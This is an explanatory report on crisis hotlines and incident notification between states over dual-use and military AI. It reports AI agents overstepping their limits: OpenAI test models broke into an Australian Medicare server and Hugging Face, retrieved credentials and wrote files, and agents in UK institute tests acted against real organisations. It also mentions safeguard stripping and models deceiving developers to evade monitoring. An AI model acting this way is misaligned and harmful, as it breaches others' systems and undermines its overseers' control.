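# Crisis communication and risk notification between states over dual-use and military AI

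## Dual-use AI, crises, and the tools states have for talking in them

Crisis communication is the exchange of urgent messages between governments trying to keep an incident from becoming a war. Risk notification is slower and more routine. In it, one state tells another, in an agreed form, that a dangerous event has happened or is about to happen. Governments developed both for nuclear missiles, warships, epidemics and computer intrusions, and have begun to adapt them to artificial intelligence. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

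Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, gets into a power company's control network. The engineers see an intruder working faster than a person could. It has begun changing settings on equipment that also supplies a naval base, and the traffic comes from servers abroad. The agent may belong to a foreign army, a criminal, or a software firm that sent it to look for something and did not intend it to enter this network. Ministers want to know within the hour whether their country is under attack, and the people who could answer quickest are in another country.

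Parts of this have already happened. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. Two US congressional committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download such tools and models, so their use does not show that the Chinese government was behind the attack. An individual can do a good deal with them. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the messaging app Telegram to order DeepSeek to scan for weak systems, break in and take data.

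### What separates a model from a missile

Dual-use AI is AI that serves both civilian and military purposes with little or no change. It differs from missiles, which states buy and store, and whose launchers an adversary can often count in satellite images. An AI model is a computer file, and private companies train most of the leading models and sell access to ordinary customers. Some companies also release open-weight models, publishing the numerical values the model learned in training so that a bank or a military unit can run it on its own machines and alter it.

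The House committees contrasted Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which the United States has spent years trying to remove. Equipment stays where it is installed, but a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Copies also do not reliably keep their safeguards. The committees estimated that stripping them from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model that had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees were arguing for less use of Chinese models, but their point about copying applies to open-weight models from any country.

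Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, identified two difficulties in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The first is that software with military uses, such as cyberattack tools, is likely to be on both civilian and military networks. The second is that, within the armed forces, an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI from one that does not. Research on earlier dual-use technologies suggests that cooperation is hardest where outsiders cannot tell civilian from military uses.

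### The same models in offices and armed forces

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). These networks are Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. More than 1.3 million personnel had used commercial models on GenAI.mil, the department's less restricted platform, within five months of its launch.

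Much of that is office work, but Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American practice, also collects reports of AI in operations. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the use of Palantir's targeting system, Maven, in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Neither account shows how much a general-purpose model contributed to any particular decision.

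For China the evidence consists mostly of purchasing notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the House findings, lists several:

- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's models for an office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and with Qwen, the model family of the retailer Alibaba.
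- In May it asked for four commercial model families to run on an internal network with no internet connection.
- In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack".

A notice records what a buyer wants. The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

The rental company Airbnb also uses customised versions of Qwen, running on servers in the United States, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Someone who finds a Qwen model on a foreign server therefore learns very little about what the server is for.

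A model's country of origin also doesn't determine whose military can benefit from it. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence work. An American company's product may therefore have shaped a Chinese military system without the company or either government arranging it.

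### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private development also raises the question of who decides what a military model may do, which Anthropic and the US government have been fighting over in court. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for domestic surveillance. The company also trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

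Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he demanded that Anthropic accept that term by the 27th, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In March, AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) described Claude as the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) operating on the Pentagon's classified systems.

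The appeals court sided with the government on 25 September by two votes to one. One of its reasons, which bears directly on crises, was that a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation then under way had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

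A government that is unsure how its own supplier's software will behave will struggle to give another government assurances about it. The replacement contracts do not obviously help. According to press reports relayed by Fudan University, Google's contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against autonomous weapons without proper human supervision but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. A Chinese official cannot tell from an American company's published rules of use what the American military may do with the product. In March, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman warned that the "unrestricted application of AI by the military" risked a runaway technology, at about the same time as China's armed forces were seeking to buy command servers.

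### How a crisis starts and grows

A crisis is a short period in which governments see a heightened risk of armed conflict and must make decisions under time pressure. The standard example is October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, not every increase in violence is escalation. Thresholds depend on what each side believes, so one side may see a threshold where the other does not. A side can cross a threshold unintentionally in two ways that matter for AI.

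Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows because of an event that no government ordered. For example, a company's malfunctioning AI agent might black out a port during a naval standoff, and the victim might fire on a patrol boat in reply. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act looks more threatening to the other than intended. RAND's analysts describe a case from NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders took the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

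The power-grid intrusion could cause either inadvertent or accidental escalation. An army might order an agent to map a rival's grid without changing anything, and the rival might take the mapping for preparation to attack. Any escalation that followed would be inadvertent. If the agent then tripped a circuit breaker without being told to, the resulting escalation would be accidental. The two cases call for different messages. A government can disown a malfunction and promise to stop it, but to calm fears about the mapping, it would have to explain an operation it had ordered and would rather not admit to.

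Nobody knows where the thresholds for such events lie, possibly including the governments concerned. RAND's analysts observed that, after decades of thinking about escalation, American officials could not say with certainty how their own government would respond to the deliberate destruction of US satellites. People have been thinking about AI agents in power grids for much less time. Countries also disagree about who would be responsible for dealing with them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that some states count protecting critical infrastructure among their armed forces' tasks while others confine the military to the battlefield. An intrusion that one country refers to a general might therefore go to an energy regulator in another.

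Leaders deliberately ordering retaliation against the wrong party, or for an accident, is a likelier danger than machines starting a war on their own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS, 2024). This is a serious argument that the worry about AI is overdone, and it seems right as a reason to doubt stories in which machines start wars. But leaders can authorise a war on a false belief about who did what. Analysts at HCSS, a Dutch strategic studies centre, noted that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in its own right, even if the original stakes were small. Persi Paoli and colleagues added that AI which speeds up military decisions raises the risk of miscalculation.

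### Four jobs and the tools for them

Discussions of AI and international security often conflate four tasks: preventing incidents, warning other states about them, managing a crisis under way, and limiting weapons. Success at one does not bring success at the others. A hotline can work perfectly without slowing an arms race, and states that have banned a weapon may still not know whom to call in a crisis. Separating the tasks is also politically useful, because a government can agree to a hotline without giving up any weapons.

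The table matches each main tool with the job it does best. Its AI examples are adapted from proposals Kahl made for the United States and China.

| Tool | What it is | Main job | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A reserved, always available line between two governments or armed forces for urgent messages | Managing a crisis | A call, under an agreed procedure, when an AI-enabled platform has effects nobody intended |
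| Notification | A message in an agreed form about a defined kind of event, before or after it happens | Warning | Notice of an exercise with drone swarms |
| Confidence-building measure (CBM) | A step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons | Preventing incidents | Exchanging documents on how each side tests military AI, without the code |
| Arms control | An agreement that limits what weapons states may build, hold or use | Limiting weapons | A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems |

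These categories overlap. Notice of an exercise warns neighbouring states, and regular notice also builds confidence. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That understanding resembles arms control because it restricts how a state may use a weapon, but it includes no means of verification, and in practice it works more like a confidence-building measure.

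Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, instead divides the field into governance regimes, which make AI-powered military crises less likely, and preparedness regimes, which reduce the consequences of the crises that still happen. Arms control and most CBMs fall under governance, and hotlines mainly under preparedness. Notification can fall under either, since states can send a message before an exercise to help avert a crisis or after an accident to help contain one.

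Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. It begins with a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or with a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous way. The system then acts and causes damage, and the injured state repairs the damage, fights back or retaliates. Other states see only the action and its effects, so the injured state has to choose its response when a malfunction and an order can look identical. If it responds with its own AI-enabled systems, those can also fail and start the cycle again.

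Governments must choose what to govern first, but Sisson concedes that they cannot use the obvious method, multiplying probability by seriousness, because there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered crisis is. She offers two substitutes, counting the foreseeable scenarios and ranking systems by how near they are to military use, and finds no reason to trust one method over another. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, agrees that the data on real military AI failures are too thin to estimate probabilities and prefers to start with the systems closest to deployment. Preparedness depends less on these estimates, because two governments can decide who will handle crisis calls without first agreeing on which accident is most likely.

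Sisson's scheme has an important gap for dual-use AI. Every crisis in it starts with a military application or a government's decision, but the agent in the power grid may have come from a software firm or a thief. Sun proposed sorting risks by whether a government, a non-state actor or a flaw in the technology set them off. Sun's categories would cover the break-ins at the South Korean banks, which Sisson's starting points leave out.

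## Which AI incidents another state should hear about, and who knows first

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorised access, whether by malfunction, misuse or acting beyond its instructions. Most of these events do not concern foreign governments, and a ministry that reported them all would make the few important ones easy to miss. By October 2026 OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Two states have to agree which AI incidents to report before they can warn each other about them.

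### Three possible tests

The obvious test is serious harm, under which a government would report an event that had killed or injured people or done heavy damage. Officials can usually establish this afterwards, and safety regulators in many industries already use such a test. But harm often becomes apparent late. In the power-grid intrusion, the engineers don't know at first whether anybody will be hurt, and a crisis could begin before they find out.

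Another possible test is whether the event had a cross-border effect. The state where it began would tell any state whose people or systems it reached, even if the damage was slight. Governments accepted a duty of this kind for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, and international health rules contain a related one for epidemics. This test is hard to apply to software because almost everything software does crosses borders. An agent doing ordinary research may contact servers in a dozen countries in a morning, and its developer may not know where those servers are.

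The remaining test is how likely another government is to mistake the event for a hostile act. This test comes closest to the purpose of crisis communication, since it covers near misses and harmless intrusions that look like preparation for an attack. It is also the hardest to apply, because the sender has to guess how another government will interpret the event, and that depends on political tensions at the time. A stray login on a port's computers would cause little concern in a quiet month but a good deal during a naval standoff.

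### What the existing rules count

The OECD's definitions, which many governments borrow, are based on harm. Under its 2024 wording, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, so an intrusion that causes none of these harms is at most a hazard.

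The word "plausibly" leaves much room for interpretation. The OECD's machine-written log sorts news stories into incidents, hazards and "complementary information" (background). One of its entries, OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), collects coverage of a Wall Street Journal report from May. The software labelled the Journal's article a hazard but labelled the version in Mint, an Indian newspaper, complementary information, although the headlines were nearly the same. These labels carry no official weight, and trained officials would probably be more consistent. But two governments that promised to tell each other about hazards would still have much to settle about what counts as one.

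Laws that require companies to report incidents are narrower. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025 the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies how many days that means.

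California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage

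The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline. China's closest counterpart is a set of measures on cybersecurity incidents in general, which place the duty on the operator of the affected network rather than on the AI's developer, as the American and European laws do.

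| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
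| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (since November 2025) | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace administration |

Two days is quick for a regulator but too slow for ministers who need an answer within the hour. The Chinese deadlines are short enough to be useful in a crisis, but they depend on the victim noticing the incident.

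All four rules also serve the authorities that made them. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to postpone, come closest to providing for a message between states. Under those rules, a national authority that learns of a serious incident must notify the European Commission at once. None of the four requires anyone to consider whether a foreign government might take the incident for an attack.

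The incident-reporting duties in the AI Act and SB 53 largely exclude military AI. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a dual-use model, but not the armed forces' use of it. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report a model's error in a hospital but not the same error in a command post.

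### The Medicare case

In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The server supported a public website of summary statistics on health spending. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduced much of the company's explanation. OpenAI said the model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures and took steps that OpenAI had not authorised.

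On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Most of the dates below, in Australian eastern time, come from the account of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last two come from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

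- 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m.: After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, in the course of a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
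- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It offers a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency notices the email that day.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily sweep of the inbox.
- 14 September: After the weekend, staff start checking whether the vulnerability is real. The agency's chief information security officer gives other technology executives there "an initial heads-up".
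- 15 September: The team confirms the vulnerability.
- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 22 September: OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. Until then, Gallagher said, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes the breach public.

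The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in three months after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI discovered it, at least 29 more before OpenAI wrote to the agency, and another nine while the news moved through the Australian government. A legal deadline that begins when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second of these delays. None of the rules above required OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody died, and a statistics website is hardly critical infrastructure. The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, mentions cyberattacks and so arguably covered the case, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

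Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The first report was still inaccurate despite the extra weeks. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but in the statement it published on 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

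OpenAI's account and the government's also differed, most importantly over whether the agent had written files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the public statements of 24 September. OpenAI mentioned aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, while Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI had already told the agency privately about "a small test file", and its statement four days later confirmed that the model wrote files. Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. He also assumed a commercial motive for research that OpenAI described as a training exercise. Both said they had no evidence of access to personal medical records.

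These discrepancies arose between friendly parties who were cooperating and had time to sort them out. In a crisis, the discrepancy about files could be dangerous, because a file an intruder leaves on a government server might be a harmless test or the start of sabotage.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) on 2 October.

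It was not always clear that there had been a breach to report. At the crime bureau, a model obtained system settings and logs, but the material from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. In Victoria, OpenAI could not tell how much of the material its agents took from the health department was meant to be accessible. This makes it hard to apply a rule that unauthorised access must be reported, since often only the owner of a system can say what access it had authorised.

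The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the episode. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but not for recognising an event like this. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they did not consider the wider implications early.

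The review advised the government to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Reporting would be triggered by what the model did, so it would catch cases that the harm-based laws miss. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but they set no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). A day later, the government announced a new AI safety regulator and new requirements (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

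### Breaches during testing in July and August

The Medicare break-in came to light only because of another one. On 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported that its AI had compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a platform on which AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the limits of the hacking ability of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. After this incident, the company began reviewing its older runs. Three days after OpenAI's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the incident for Australian organisations. At that point, nobody in Australia knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

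Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude had breached three companies during tests. It later told the Australian committee that it had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

The next case involved the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the institute had set agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It thought no real-world harm had resulted, and it published a technical report within days.

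The institute could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how much they believed they were in a fictional test. A government trying to find out whether such an event was deliberate would ask about this early, but the people with the best access to the evidence were still working on it a week later.

### Where the tests disagree

Two more cases involve the armed forces. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. American forces were using Palantir's Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no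 evidence its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The other case is imaginary. A navy is practising with forty small drones in international waters when the software that keeps them together fails. A dozen fly to within a few hundred metres of a rival's destroyer, run out of power and fall into the sea. They carry no weapons, but the destroyer's captain cannot know that.

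| Case | Serious harm? | Cross-border effect? | Could it pass for a hostile act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Possibly, had the agency noticed it |
| Hugging Face | None of the kind the laws cover | Slight, since both companies are American | Unlikely, once OpenAI had owned up |
| UK institute's tests | None, the institute thought | Probably | Yes, because a government body ran the agents |
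| Minab school strike | Yes | Yes | It was one; the doubt is about the target |
| Stray drone swarm | No | Arguably not | Yes, within minutes |

A test based on harm would put Minab first and might exclude every other incident. Iran did not need a message to learn that a missile had hit a school, but Washington could have explained how it happened and whether anyone had meant it. That might have mattered, because a government will respond differently if it takes a targeting error for a policy of bombing schools. So the question of mistaken hostility should cover both accidents that look like attacks and attacks whose purpose the other side may misread, because inadvertent escalation starts with such misreadings.

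The drone swarm is the opposite case. It injures nobody, breaks nothing and enters nobody's territory, so a government that reported only serious harm or cross-border effects would not have to report it. But the destroyer's captain might still open fire. Only the test of whether an incident could be mistaken for a hostile act covers this case, and the message would have to be sent within minutes.

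In the Medicare case, the answer depends on whose server the agent entered. Australia is an American ally, and nobody in its government seems to have suspected the US government. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, investigators who traced the intrusion would have found OpenAI's software copying credentials and writing files on a government machine. OpenAI is one of the companies that agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, so the investigators would have had reason to doubt that the agent was looking for the price of skin cream. The British tests raise the same difficulty more clearly, because the government could not have blamed a private company for them.

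None of the three tests gives a strong reason to inform a foreign government about the Hugging Face incident, but it was the most useful warning of the summer because it led OpenAI to look for other breaches and find them. This is a good argument for also sharing information about hazards, in regular, non-urgent reports.

Harm is a useful test because a government cannot easily argue that it doesn't apply. Under a test of mistaken hostility, a state that would rather stay silent can always decide that no reasonable person would have misread the event. A cross-border test is firmer, because investigators can often check where an agent went. It makes sense to combine the tests, so that an AI incident is reportable to another state if it reached that state's people or systems without permission, or if that state could detect it and misread it as hostile. The amount of harm would help decide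 how senior the recipient should be.

Under this definition, the Medicare breach and the drone swarm are reportable, and so are the British tests if any of the targets were abroad. The Hugging Face case is not reportable, except perhaps as a hazard. Minab qualifies only if an AI error or careless use of AI contributed to the choice of target, and only the Pentagon can establish that.

Different people are able to judge the two halves of the definition. A company can usually work out which systems its agent entered and who owns them, but it cannot judge how a foreign general staff will read the intrusion, and it may not know that the two navies are facing each other that week. Its home government may know both, but only if the company has told it about the intrusion. Companies would therefore have to report to their own governments at a much lower threshold than governments use with each other.

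### From company to home government to foreign government

With civilian models, the developer usually knows first. PM&C's reviewers wrote that AI developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour, and Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. But developers have to look for incidents, and that can be expensive. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few companies could afford that, and searching old records is too slow for a crisis anyway. The UK institute had not built its monitoring to watch tests as they ran, and it has since recommended real-time monitoring to other testers.

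The developer must then tell somebody. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the current reporting laws are state laws. Developers report to California's emergency office and, from January, to New York's financial regulator, neither of which conducts foreign policy. California's office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, and an intrusion as harmless as the Medicare one would probably never reach it. The White House could therefore first learn from a foreign leader that an American company's agent had entered a server belonging to that leader's government.

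OpenAI skipped this stage and wrote directly to the Australian agency. That is sensible for technical details, because the server's owner needs them to fix the vulnerability, and going through two governments would delay the fix. But a company can't speak for its government. If the server had been Chinese, OpenAI could have explained by email what the model was looking for. It could not have assured Beijing that American intelligence had no part in it, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe that from a Pentagon supplier. That assurance has to come from Washington, which can give it only after hearing from the company and checking with its own agencies.

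No general rule requires the home government to pass anything on, and it may hold back for reasons of secrecy or liability. It also has to choose whom to tell. States divide responsibility for infrastructure differently, so a warning sent to the sending agency's foreign counterpart may reach the wrong ministry.

A message can also be delayed after it arrives. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox, then over a weekend, and its news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The email described a vulnerability, and the agency's staff handled it as one, first checking whether the flaw was real. It also said that an OpenAI model had made the server carry out instructions and had read internal files, but the government's procedures were not designed to flag such an event for ministers. The tabled messages show that staff later worried OpenAI would announce the breach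 before the Australian government was ready. OpenAI has since set up a taskforce of Australian experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

The company that built an AI model is not always the first to know about an incident. A developer that publishes an open-weight model doesn't see what people do with it on their own machines, so the first to know may be a criminal or the victim. A company that supplies a military may know just as little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). In such a case the armed forces hold the records, and no outside company can tell if they don't disclose an incident.

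## Hotlines between leaders and armed forces

A hotline gives a government a direct way to tell a rival about an incident and reach someone who can act on the message. Callers can say whatever they like, whereas a notification follows an agreed form. In ordinary diplomacy, a message passes through embassies and ministries, where officials translate, discuss and summarise it before anyone senior sees it. A hotline skips most of these officials, which saves time but means fewer people check the message.

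Governments sometimes send notifications over a hotline too. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to use theirs to announce missile launches and other military activities that the other side might misunderstand, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), a survey of hotlines around the world.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because they had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis. Letters between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that the embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger and "could only pray" that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. On 27 October 1962 Khrushchev broadcast a reply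 on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and no quick way to ask what he meant.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had suggested a direct line in 1958, but negotiations stalled until after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control", although it did not restrict any weapons.

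The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which Charles Stelle signed for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union, set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each end had teleprinters, which send and print typed text, but no telephone. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the technicians' messages and took over if the cable failed.

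*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains why the planners dropped their original idea of a telephone. Leaders talking live might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or make a hasty decision, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Text gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient, who could always consult the original. To make this possible, each government supplied four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet to the other.

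Both governments sent their messages in code. Each made the tapes that the other needed to decode its messages and delivered the tapes through the other's embassy. Operators tested the line every hour. For these tests, according to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, the Americans typically sent passages from Shakespeare, an encyclopedia or news reports, and the Soviets sent pages from a Russian dictionary or articles from the newspaper *Pravda*. Engineers later added satellite links, fax and, in 2008, email.

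### What leaders did with it in 1967 and 1973

The superpowers first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when US-backed Israel fought Soviet-backed Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Neither superpower had used it during the three weeks in which the crisis built up. Between 5 and 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages.

The line worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the American forces heading for the scene were going only to investigate. Without this message, Moscow might have thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

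Two days earlier Johnson had denied reports that American aircraft were fighting alongside Israel, and pointed out that Moscow knew where the US aircraft carriers were. The Soviet government checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the accusation.

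On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but made no threats in his replies. After six messages in just over three hours, Israel halted and the crisis passed. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. Kosygin's message certainly did, but it might have been more dangerous if the Soviet government had been considering intervention and said nothing.

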